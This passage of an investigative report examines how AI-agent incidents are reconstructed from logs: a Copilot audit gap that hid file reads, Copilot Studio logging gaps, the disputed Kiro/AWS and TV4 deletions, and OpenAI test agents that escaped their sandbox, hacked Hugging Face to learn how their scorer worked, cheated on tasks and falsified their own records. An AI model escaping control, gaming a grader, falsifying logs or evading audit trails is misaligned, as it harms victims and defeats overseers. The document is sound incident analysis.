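Tomas resigns in June 2025, and in July a competitor starts undercutting each of his old company's prices by a few cents. The company searches the audit log for the price list and finds only one name, Ingrid, a colleague who opened it in May. Tomas has three Copilot records from 20 May, but none lists a file, so the company clears him and accuses Ingrid.

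Ingrid's entry is still good evidence that her account opened the file, but investigators can't conclude from it that no other account did, because the log may not have recorded every reader.

How far should the missing entry count in Tomas's favour? As with a search that finds nothing, the odds that he read the file shrink by a factor of $1 - d$, where $d$ is now the chance that the log would have recorded the read. Say the odds were even beforehand. If the log catches 95% of reads, the chance that Tomas read the list falls from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose there is one chance in five that, if he read it, he used the method from Bargury's talk, which leaves no entry:

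$$1 - d = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.24$$

The chance that he read it is then about 19%. If the company were sure he would have used the method, the chance would stay at 50% despite the missing entry.

The failure rate varies from person to person, because someone who wants to hide a read has a strong reason to ask Copilot to leave out the link, and most people have little. A missing entry is therefore a weaker defence for someone with a motive to hide a read. It isn't evidence of guilt either, since Tomas's records could look the same if he had asked Copilot to shorten three paragraphs he had pasted in.

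The company can narrow the question by checking who had permission to open the price list in May, because Copilot can read only what its user is allowed to see. If Tomas had no access, the company can clear him despite the gap in the log. This check won't rule out many people in a company with loose permissions. Security experts told John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, that the problem is how much employees turn out to have access to.

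A complete record can also make users appear to have done more than they did. Redmond notes that Copilot may open files briefly while it looks for an answer. If Ingrid's entry had come from Copilot, it would show that Copilot read the price list on her behalf, but not that she had asked for it or seen any prices.

### Records that could fill the gap

The stored conversation is the best substitute. If Tomas used the method, his prompt should contain the instruction not to link to the file, and Copilot's answer should contain the prices. He would have trouble explaining that instruction. Investigators can retrieve the prompt and the answer with the legal-search tool or with a programming interface for Copilot's interaction history.

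When Redmond examined his own mailbox after the fix, the stored copy of the conversation also listed the files Copilot had consulted. He thought Microsoft had changed what it keeps there. If so, a copy from May 2025 would probably contain the conversation but not the file list, and the investigator would have to work out from Copilot's answer that it had used the price list.

The conversation may be gone, depending on the company's retention policy in May 2025. Microsoft has been changing these policies. *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* (Redmond, 2026) describes how Microsoft is separating Copilot conversations from the rules for Teams.

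Sometimes the text of a prompt exists but the investigator can't see it. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) explains that the audit record and the text reach Microsoft's compliance portal by separate routes, so one can appear without the other. An investigator whose account lacks the right role sees the record with a blank where the prompt should be. Auditing is also off by default on Microsoft's small-business licences. The command that checks this setting gives the correct answer in one Microsoft administration tool but always returns "False" in another.

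Bertram recommends sending Copilot a harmless prompt that contains a unique phrase and then searching for that phrase. This is a good way to check whether logging works today, but it can't show whether logging worked in May 2025.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have said whether it repaired the old records. Neither Korman nor Redmond mentions a repair, and Redmond's test covered only a new conversation. A customer could check by finding a stored answer from before July 2025 that plainly summarises a file, then seeing whether the audit record for that exchange now lists the file. Microsoft might hold server logs that would show Copilot reading the file, but it hasn't said so.

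The missing entries could still affect new investigations of old incidents. When Microsoft (2026) announced its June playbook for Copilot incidents, it wrote that the data available to investigators captures "which resources were involved", but it didn't mention the 2025 gap. TechInformed reports that investigators following the playbook use the files listed in that data to work out the "blast radius", meaning how much data an incident exposed. For an incident in the affected period, they could underestimate the exposure.

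### Copilot Studio changes that left no event

Ten days after Korman's article appeared, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found gaps in Microsoft's records of administrative changes to custom agents built with its Copilot Studio tool. Microsoft publishes a list of the changes it logs. For Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), the researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log showed only the agent's creation and a general event for calls to the service. Four kinds of event were still missing after 24 hours.

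| Change to the agent | What an intruder could do with it | Retest in October 2025 | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Open the agent to anonymous users | Logged | Logged inconsistently |
| Detailed logging settings | Stop recording conversations | Logged | Logged inconsistently |
| Sharing | Give other employees access | Logged | No new fault reported |
| Publication | Put the changes into effect | Logged | No new fault reported |

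Together these gaps could have hidden an entire theft. An intruder with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, switched off the detailed log, published the agent and then questioned it anonymously from outside. None of the changes would have produced an event, and the questions wouldn't have produced interaction records, because Copilot creates those only for logged-in users. Datadog presented this as a possibility and reported no real case.

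Microsoft rated the problem "important", as it had Korman's, and fixed the logging of all four events by October. In November Datadog found two of them missing again. Microsoft promised another fix for January 2026, but in March it said its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault.

Both sides may have reported their tests accurately, since an intermittent fault is easy to miss. If an event fails to appear three times in ten, a single test will look fine 70% of the time, and ten tests in a row will look fine about 3% of the time. Datadog warns at the start of its post that two events are unreliable, but later says they are "now logging correctly" and recommends searching for them. A security team that ran those searches and found nothing might wrongly conclude that nobody had changed the settings.

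A customer's test suggests that some changes may leave a record under the wrong name. In February 2026, sachinajjaplar reported in *Copilot Studio Auditing* (2026) changing an agent's authentication and finding an event for an icon change. The label may be wrong. But Microsoft says one action can trigger several events, so the icon event may be a side effect and the authentication event may have been missing. In either case, a search for the authentication event's documented name would have found nothing.

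Datadog suggests looking instead at sign-ins to Copilot Studio and at general calls to the service. These show who was working with agents at the time, but not what they changed. The standard conversation transcripts leave out conversations in Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Sayali-MSFT (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum. The detailed log can capture users' messages and the agent's replies, but an intruder could have switched it off. The agent's current settings would show whether it still accepts anonymous users, but not who removed the login requirement or when.

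## Two disputes over whether an agent was to blame: an AWS outage and a lost television season

Masad, Grigorev and Crane all accepted that an agent had deleted the data, and people then argued about who should have prevented it. In two disputes in 2026, companies denied that AI was the cause. Amazon blamed user error for an AWS interruption, although its engineers had reportedly let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make the change that led to it. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 said that human error, not an AI agent, had caused the loss of a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. Outsiders cannot check either denial because the relevant records are private.

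### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

According to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026), AWS engineers let Kiro make some changes in mid-December 2025, and a system customers use then went down for 13 hours. The newspaper's sources, four people familiar with the matter, said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings the system ran on. Rebuilding an environment is an ordinary way to clear a fault, and does no harm if nobody is using it.

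The system was Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending. Amazon said the interruption affected only "parts of mainland China", according to the newspaper's March follow-up, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that often criticises the company, describes the action as a "teardown-and-replace" through CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform. That would narrow down which command was run, but Amazon hasn't confirmed the newsletter's description.

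Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, so Kiro could presumably do anything the engineer's access allowed. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required. Three employees described an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. A senior employee quoted by The Decoder counted "at least two production outages" and called them small but foreseeable.

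### Amazon's reply

The story led Techmeme, a widely followed news aggregator, for seven hours before Amazon issued what GeekWire called an unusual public rebuttal. In its post of 20 February, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the problem was a misconfigured role, which at AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It also said that the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it.

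Amazon didn't say in the post how long the interruption lasted or what Kiro had done. It called the event "brief" and, as Engadget noted, objected to the word "outage".

Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". These are separate controls. Permissions determine what a command can do once it runs, while Kiro's prompt lets a person stop the command before it runs. Overly broad permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why the prompt didn't prevent it. The engineer may have approved the deletion, as Grigorev did, or may have switched the prompts off. If the engineer read the command and approved it, "user error" is a fair description. If Kiro ran it without anyone seeing it, Amazon's claim that this was "not an AI autonomy issue" is much harder to defend.

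| Question | Financial Times' sources | Amazon | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which service failed? | A cost tool for customers | Cost Explorer | Both sides agree |
| For how long? | 13 hours | "Brief" | The service's monitoring history |
| What deleted the environment? | Kiro | No direct answer | Kiro's session and the audit log |
| Did a person approve it? | No second approval was required | No direct answer | Kiro's prompts and AWS's change approvals |
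| Why was the access so broad? | AI tools got the operator's permissions | Someone misconfigured a role | The role's settings and their history |
| Was there a second incident? | Yes, with Q Developer | None that "impacted AWS" | The internal review of that incident |

The disagreement in the last row may be smaller than it looks. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it had told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". The second incident could have happened but disrupted only internal systems.

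AWS wrote an internal report on the December interruption but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon was the vendor, operator and platform provider, as Replit was in the SaaStr case, so it should have every record in the table.

Kiro probably did delete the environment, though this is an inference from a carefully worded statement. Amazon denied that AI was the cause, but it did not deny that Kiro performed the deletion. It had every reason to deny this if its logs showed otherwise, and it was willing to call the newspaper's claim about the second event false. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* presents the denial in its headline as a confirmation, but the article's evidence is a spokesperson repeating Amazon's position.

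### The last action and the condition that allowed it

If Kiro deleted the environment using a role that should not have permitted it, the newspaper's sources and Amazon are describing the same event. The deletion was the last action before the interruption, and the role allowed it. A common test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. Both pass, because Kiro's command would have failed with a narrower role, and the broad role would have done no damage that day if Kiro had run a different command. In the framework of Ezell and colleagues, the role is a contextual factor and Kiro's choice looks like a decision-making error, and an investigator would record both.

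Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the interruption leaves out how likely each tool was to cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AWS makes 1,000 repairs using the faulty role. Engineers working by hand would delete a live environment in one of them, and Kiro would in 20. With a correct role, neither could. Fixing the role would then prevent every interruption, as Amazon says, but handing the work to Kiro would still have made an interruption 20 times as likely, as its employees say. Amazon could estimate Kiro's rate by replaying the session, but it hasn't published an estimate.

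People also tend to call a condition "the cause" when it departs from what they consider normal. An engineer who considers tight permissions normal will say the role caused the outage, while a colleague who considers it normal not to rebuild a live system during a repair will say Kiro did.

Amazon's remedy doesn't show whether the agent was to blame either. The company made peer review mandatory for production access, which could catch a bad command from a person or an agent. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't said who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by agents. If the engineer who started the agent can also be its reviewer, the rule adds little protection.

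A similar argument followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. A briefing note for engineers listed "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards among the "contributing factors", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a reprint of Financial Times reporting. In a second correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that "the cause was unrelated to AI". It blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. Naming a single cause encourages readers to choose between an engineer's mistake, weak limits and an AI tool, although a list of contributing factors can include all three.

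Fortune cites a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Staff may have removed it because further checks showed it was wrong, or because it was embarrassing. The document's edit history and any comments might show which.

### How the story of the lost season spread

The production company Mastiff was making *The Challenge Sverige* for TV4, which planned to premiere the season on 22 November 2026. On the morning of 14 October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit and that the agent had erased it.

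At 11:11, the news site Omni published a summary of the story, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), under a headline stating without attribution that an AI agent had deleted the season. TV4 had confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it didn't know about the AI claim. Eight minutes later, Ålandstidningen published a version from the Swedish news agency TT, *Tekniskt haveri* (2026), which mentioned only the technical breakdown in its headline and summary.

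By mid-afternoon, Euronews had published the story in about a dozen languages, and its *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) presented the AI claim as disputed. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* called the agent "rogue" and put a joke by the show's host, Ahmed Berhan, in a headline: "I knew AI would be the death of me". *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Berhan first asked the reporter "Is it true?!", so he was reacting to the claim and had no evidence to add. His joke may still have sounded like confirmation from inside the production.

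After Aftonbladet's first article, TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told the newspaper that the loss was instead due to the "human factor" and a backup that hadn't worked. Later articles included her denial, but some still repeated the AI version. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline but presents the AI version as fact in the text. On 16 October, Utley's (2026) headline was still *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*.

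Three days later, the television trade press had reversed the story. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, treated TV4's denial as conclusive. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* kept closer to the evidence by attributing the explanation to TV4. Nobody had published a log, a session or a report in those five days, so the headlines had changed because a named executive had contradicted unnamed sources.

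### What TV4 ruled out

Aftonbladet's sources gave a specific sequence of events, but the published accounts don't name the agent, say what Mastiff had asked it to do or explain how the sources knew. Lindqvist spoke on the record and presumably could question Mastiff. But TV4 did not run the production itself. Its press officer, Ludvig Ternstedt, said that the production had told the broadcaster about a technical fault, as Elmelund (2026), in *Medie*, quotes him. (Elmelund also gives the premiere as 22 September, which had already passed.)

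Lindqvist did not rule out AI involvement, as Landymore observed. Landymore quotes her, in translation, as saying that this was not an "AI agent that acted independently", and that most production companies use AI in their work, which was "a completely different matter".

An assistant editor might, for example, ask an agent to free up server space. The agent might propose deleting a folder that contains the finished episodes, and the editor might approve without looking inside. Aftonbladet's sources would then be accurate in saying that an AI agent deleted the season, and so would Lindqvist in saying that the agent hadn't acted independently and that a person had made a mistake.

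Priestley, by contrast, reports that TV4 investigated and found human error "with no AI involved". If TV4 established this, Aftonbladet's sources were wrong. But she doesn't quote the finding or explain how TV4 reached it, and the phrase may be a firmer version of what Lindqvist had said.

An agent using an editor's login would appear in the server's log as the editor, as in Dana's case. So to rule out an agent, TV4 or Mastiff would also have needed to check the editor's computer for an agent session and list every program that could reach the server.

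Lindqvist called the failed backup "the big problem". The failure explains why Mastiff had to edit the season again, but not who or what deleted the first edit. The backup software's log could show when it last made a good copy and whether it had warned anyone since. The unedited footage survived, but the editing work was lost. Omni put the loss at many hundreds of days of work, and Landymore put it at a year.

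Mastiff does not appear to have published a record of the deletion or a statement about it. The loss and the failed backup are well supported by public evidence, but the involvement of an agent is not. A catalogue of agent incidents should therefore omit the case or mark it as unconfirmed. It should include the Kiro case even if Amazon is right about the role.

### What each side gains from its description

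Amazon sells Kiro, and told the Financial Times that customer growth was strong. Calling the outage "user error" protects the product, but it blames an Amazon engineer and Amazon's own access settings. Amazon could also use the same explanation if a customer's Kiro deletes something under an overly broad role, and the blame would then fall on the customer.

The employees who spoke to the newspaper had reasons to blame the tool. AWS had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking their use closely, though some employees doubted that the tools were suitable for most of their work. An engineer who has to use an agent would not want to take sole blame for what it does. But the employees were also well placed to know what had happened, so their motive to blame the tool is a reason to seek the records rather than dismiss their account.

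A supplier's mistake is easier for TV4 to explain to viewers than an AI agent running uncontrolled on a server. Lindqvist referred to "their backup", which placed the failure at Mastiff, and stressed that the raw material was safe. The motives of Aftonbladet's sources are unknown. The sources may have seen the agent's session or been repeating talk from the editing rooms.

Journalists could fit the story to earlier cases. Prada introduced it as a repeat of the PocketOS deletion, which he wrongly described as the loss of the code that ran the business. Earlier cases made it plausible that an agent was to blame, but they are not evidence of what happened on Mastiff's server.

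Mastiff is probably best placed to settle the question, but it has little to gain by doing so, because it would have to explain the backup whatever its records showed. The records could also confirm that one of its own people had deleted a finished season, or they could implicate the agent and raise the question of who had given it access.

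## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked them to attack anyone. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its products, but meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some of them reached the internet anyway and took over a customer's machine at the cloud company Modal to use as a base. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied credentials, private code and data.

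Three groups have published detailed reconstructions of this break-in, whereas Amazon and Mastiff kept their records private. Hugging Face used its own logs and some that the agents had left on the machine at Modal, and OpenAI used the records of its test environment. The third group was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), uses transcripts and messages that OpenAI gave them.

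### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several signals. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the whole attack to an autonomous agent system but could not name the model or its owner.

Hugging Face's evidence consisted of commands, addresses and accounts, none of which identified the model responsible. Much of the activity came through the machine at Modal, and some of it used credentials of ordinary Hugging Face users that the agents had found on the public internet. The speed and volume suggested that software was choosing the actions. An unreleased research model, run by its own developer, OpenAI, carried out most of the activity. Hugging Face had considered two other explanations, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an unrestricted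 open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

Hugging Face may have had a clue that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI later reported that the name of one of its internal servers had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, and Wijk and colleagues mention that Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic from an OpenAI server. Neither account gives the date when Hugging Face's staff noticed. An OpenAI address would have been a good reason to call OpenAI, but it wouldn't have proved that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because an intruder could have been routing traffic through OpenAI's systems.

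On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. While forcing the agents out, Hugging Face had retrieved some of their logs from the machine at Modal. It then matched the actions in those logs with its platform logs from its API and the servers that process datasets.

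An investigator who finds the same action in both sets of logs knows what the agent sent and what it achieved. The logs from Modal show what the agents tried to do, but most of the attempts failed. The platform logs show what happened on Hugging Face's servers, though a single request there can look like normal use.

The true total is probably higher, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs and the agents also reached its systems by other routes. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026), noting that it had sent every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. "Destructive" must have a narrow meaning here, because OpenAI reports that the agents also changed a private code repository and started their own programs on connected systems.

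### Reading the attack log with AI

The log contained more commands than a few people could read quickly, and many of the attacking agents' programs were encrypted. Hugging Face decided to have AI agents analyse the log and first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required sending these models real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

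Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The company used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched, separate real damage from decoys and decipher most of the encrypted programs. It estimated that this work took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

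Hugging Face advised others to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a trusted-access programme for defenders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That should help Hugging Face in a future incident, but a small business without its own hardware or a place in such a programme could still be unable to get a capable model to analyse its logs.

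The disclosure reports how much time the model saved but not how often it misread the log. Investigators can partly check the model's reading against the platform logs, since a wrongly deciphered command probably won't match what the server did at that moment. They can't use those logs to check actions that never reached Hugging Face.

### The alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the same behaviour weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving one another notes in May in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had not meant them to communicate this way.

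| Date | What staff noticed | What they concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the notes, and forbidden internet access | Not reported | Not reported |
| 27 June | An agent scanning the internal network | ExploitGym agents were passing notes through the package service and reaching other systems from it | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert after the service had crashed | Someone or something had gained administrator control of the service | Took it offline, kept its storage, revoked credentials |
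| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | An ExploitGym run was responsible, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the evaluation |

The decision on 27 June not to stop the run looks worst in hindsight. The on-call staff had correctly worked out that agents were using the package service to communicate, but advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator control of the service on 26 June, and they kept it until 5 July.

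OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the message board and its importance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI's responders had described the board a week earlier, so apparently the finding either never reached those leaders or reached them without an explanation of why it mattered. The notes from the 27 June investigation and the shift handover would show which, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

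OpenAI responded in July by rebuilding the service and reporting the software flaw to the company that makes Artifactory. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. The responders had fixed what Ezell and colleagues call a contextual factor, in this case a weak service within the agents' reach, but had not yet asked why the agents kept looking for a way out.

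Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the crash had led OpenAI to discover the compromise. The agents had accidentally drawn attention to themselves by overloading the service, and might have kept control for longer if they hadn't.

### A request to revoke credentials

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. At that point OpenAI was not investigating whether its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives the date of this contact as 16 July.

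The alert of 19 July led responders to an account at another company, where agents had been storing files. The responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files, and on 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems.

OpenAI says this match made it *possible* that both companies were investigating the same incident. The caution was justified because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. Hugging Face then reported that its evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account, and an unrelated attacker is unlikely to have left both.

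Hugging Face held part of the evidence and OpenAI held the rest, which is the split that *Who Owns This Agent?* describes. The two parts weren't connected until a week after the intrusion ended, and neither company found the connection by searching for it. OpenAI could have searched its test environment for Hugging Face's name on 17 July. Wijk and colleagues later estimated that at the height of the attack roughly 60% of the agents' messages and files concerned it, so the search would probably have revealed the connection.

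OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Cyber Daily.

### What shared credentials did to attribution

OpenAI now knew that its agents were responsible, but it still had to work out which ones among tens of thousands. Before July, many test runs had used one shared credential for the package service. As with the "app_admin" entry in the wholesaler's database, a log entry under that credential could have come from any of those runs.

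OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs when it rebuilt the service. This didn't solve the attribution problem, because parts of the rebuilt service accepted anonymous requests and some agents later created their own accounts. The name on such an account doesn't identify a person or a particular test run. On 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and posted them for the other agents, and agents also shared credentials from Hugging Face's servers. After that, an entry in Hugging Face's logs could have come from the real user, the agent that found the key, or any of the hundreds of agents that had read the message. An investigator who looked only at the account name might have suspected a user whose only mistake was leaving a key in public.

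To find out which agent had written a message, Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for the action that created it. The names on the message board helped, but the agents had chosen their own names and sometimes impersonated one another. Eventually the agents developed a way of signing messages so that they could tell who had written them. OpenAI had the same problem telling the agents apart because they shared a credential.

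### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August, for six days in total. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with over 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran the internal research model. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, with its cyber safeguards off for the test. After the attack began, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined it, usually soon after they arrived. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

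The agents' motive arose from tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Many agents given such tasks looked for a way to cheat. They soon had a way to produce the right answers, but believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the team could tell, the scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

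Hugging Face could not have discovered this from its logs, which record what the agents took but not their beliefs about another company's scorer.

To estimate how complete its transcripts were, the team drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action behind each one. It concluded that the transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but contained only a little over 90% of that activity because many had pieces missing. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points, so the share contained in the transcripts could be in the mid-80s. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for traces of the main board, so any agent that took part only through other channels would be missing from both the transcripts and the estimate.

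The individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps, so the team reconstructed approximate times. The team also could not run the internal model. OpenAI has since restricted access to that model, so outsiders cannot replay its decisions, and researchers who later rebuilt part of the incident had to work without it.

**Who read the transcripts.** Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them, which used about $400,000 in free credit from OpenAI. The Sol agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team could check only part of it by hand. Some mistakes lasted for weeks. For example, the team thought until the third visit that "PHASEONE", the name of one of the agents under investigation, was a stage in one of those agents' joint projects.

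Besides making mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' conduct look more reasonable than it was. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and the team concedes that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Hugging Face had avoided this conflict of interest by using an unrelated developer's model, but only because the commercial models had refused. Having an unrelated model analyze a sample of the transcripts would be a fairly easy way to check the team's results.

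### Falsified records and the value of outside logs

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Every case the team found was a small test and easy to spot, but the team could not rule out better-hidden ones.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, writing that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different copy of the record from the one the team received, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Wijk and colleagues give a count (at least 96 transcripts) and an example of an altered output, so their finding deserves more weight until OpenAI explains the difference.

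This weakens the assumption in the earlier cases that the record of an agent's tool calls is reliable. When Replit's agent explained its actions badly, the obvious remedy was to check its explanation against that record. If agents can alter the record, the investigator needs another from a system the agents don't control, such as Hugging Face's server, which logs the commands it receives regardless of what the transcript at OpenAI contains. If the server log and a transcript differ about the same moment, or the log has a request that appears in no transcript, the investigator knows which transcript to distrust.

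Hugging Face's logs cover only the actions that reached its systems, so investigators can't use them to check for false entries about what an agent did inside the test environment. The agents also had full control of the machine at Modal and administrator rights on part of Hugging Face's own systems, so they could have altered logs stored there. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, lists cleaning up after itself as the last step of the agent's attack.

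A copy is safer with someone who had no part in the incident. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) reported that its monitoring had found two public repositories through which the agents passed data, and had automatically catalogued their contents and history. The agents could have deleted the repositories but not HiddenLayer's catalogue.

### Was the outside investigation independent?

Wijk and colleagues call their investigation independent and took no payment for it, but OpenAI set the dates and supplied all the data. The team could only ask for records, which an official accident inquiry can usually demand. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the arrangement. It limited the published report to thirty unedited excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The team changed some of the report's emphasis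 and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

There are still reasons to trust the result. The team published the finding about falsified records, which OpenAI can't have welcomed, and gave a different motive from the one in OpenAI's report. When the team complained about missing data, it received more. It also states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the team's conclusions, apart from the cases noted in the text.

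The limits on scope probably hampered the investigation more than the redactions did. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the training in which the behaviour developed and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's response was also out of scope, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the run continue on 27 June. That decision may matter more in determining who was at fault than anything in the transcripts.

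Hugging Face's log could be used to test whether the transcripts are complete, without depending on OpenAI. Someone could draw 100 of the log's 17,600 actions at random and count how many appear in the transcripts, as the team did with messages from the board. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Where the accounts differ

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
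|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked? | "The agent" | Agents running two models | About 700 agents |
| What did they want? | The test's solutions | The test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| When did they first have full control at Modal? | 04:01 on 9 July | 11:34 on 9 July | The morning of 9 July |
| How far did they get? | Five customer datasets, plus internal systems | Code run on 41 production servers, four private code repositories copied | Outside their scope |
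| Why did it end? | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | No full explanation | Most agents had stopped on 12 July, cause unknown |

Wijk and colleagues have better evidence of the agents' motive than Hugging Face does. Hugging Face inferred the motive from the datasets the agents took, but records of earlier test runs could contain both solutions and clues about scoring, so taking them doesn't show which the agents wanted. Wijk and colleagues had reasoning and messages that the agents wrote before and during the attack. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, but many of these agents also assigned one another work on deceiving the scorer. The motive matters for prevention because moving the solutions out of reach would remove the reason to attack if the agents wanted answers, but would do little if they wanted to deceive the scorer.

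The two times given for Modal are seven and a half hours apart. The earlier one comes from Hugging Face's timeline, as reported in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face had logs from the machine, whereas the transcripts that OpenAI gave the outside team lacked times for individual actions. A clock set to another time zone could also explain most of the gap. OpenAI and the outside team both put the first disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 on 11 July, within a few minutes of each other. Both relied on OpenAI's records, so their agreement is only weak confirmation, though Hugging Face's timeline gives the same date.

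Dubach also reports that Hugging Face corrected how long it said the attack lasted. The recovered activity covers about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. A customer deciding which of its own logs to search would need the shorter figure, with some margin for error.

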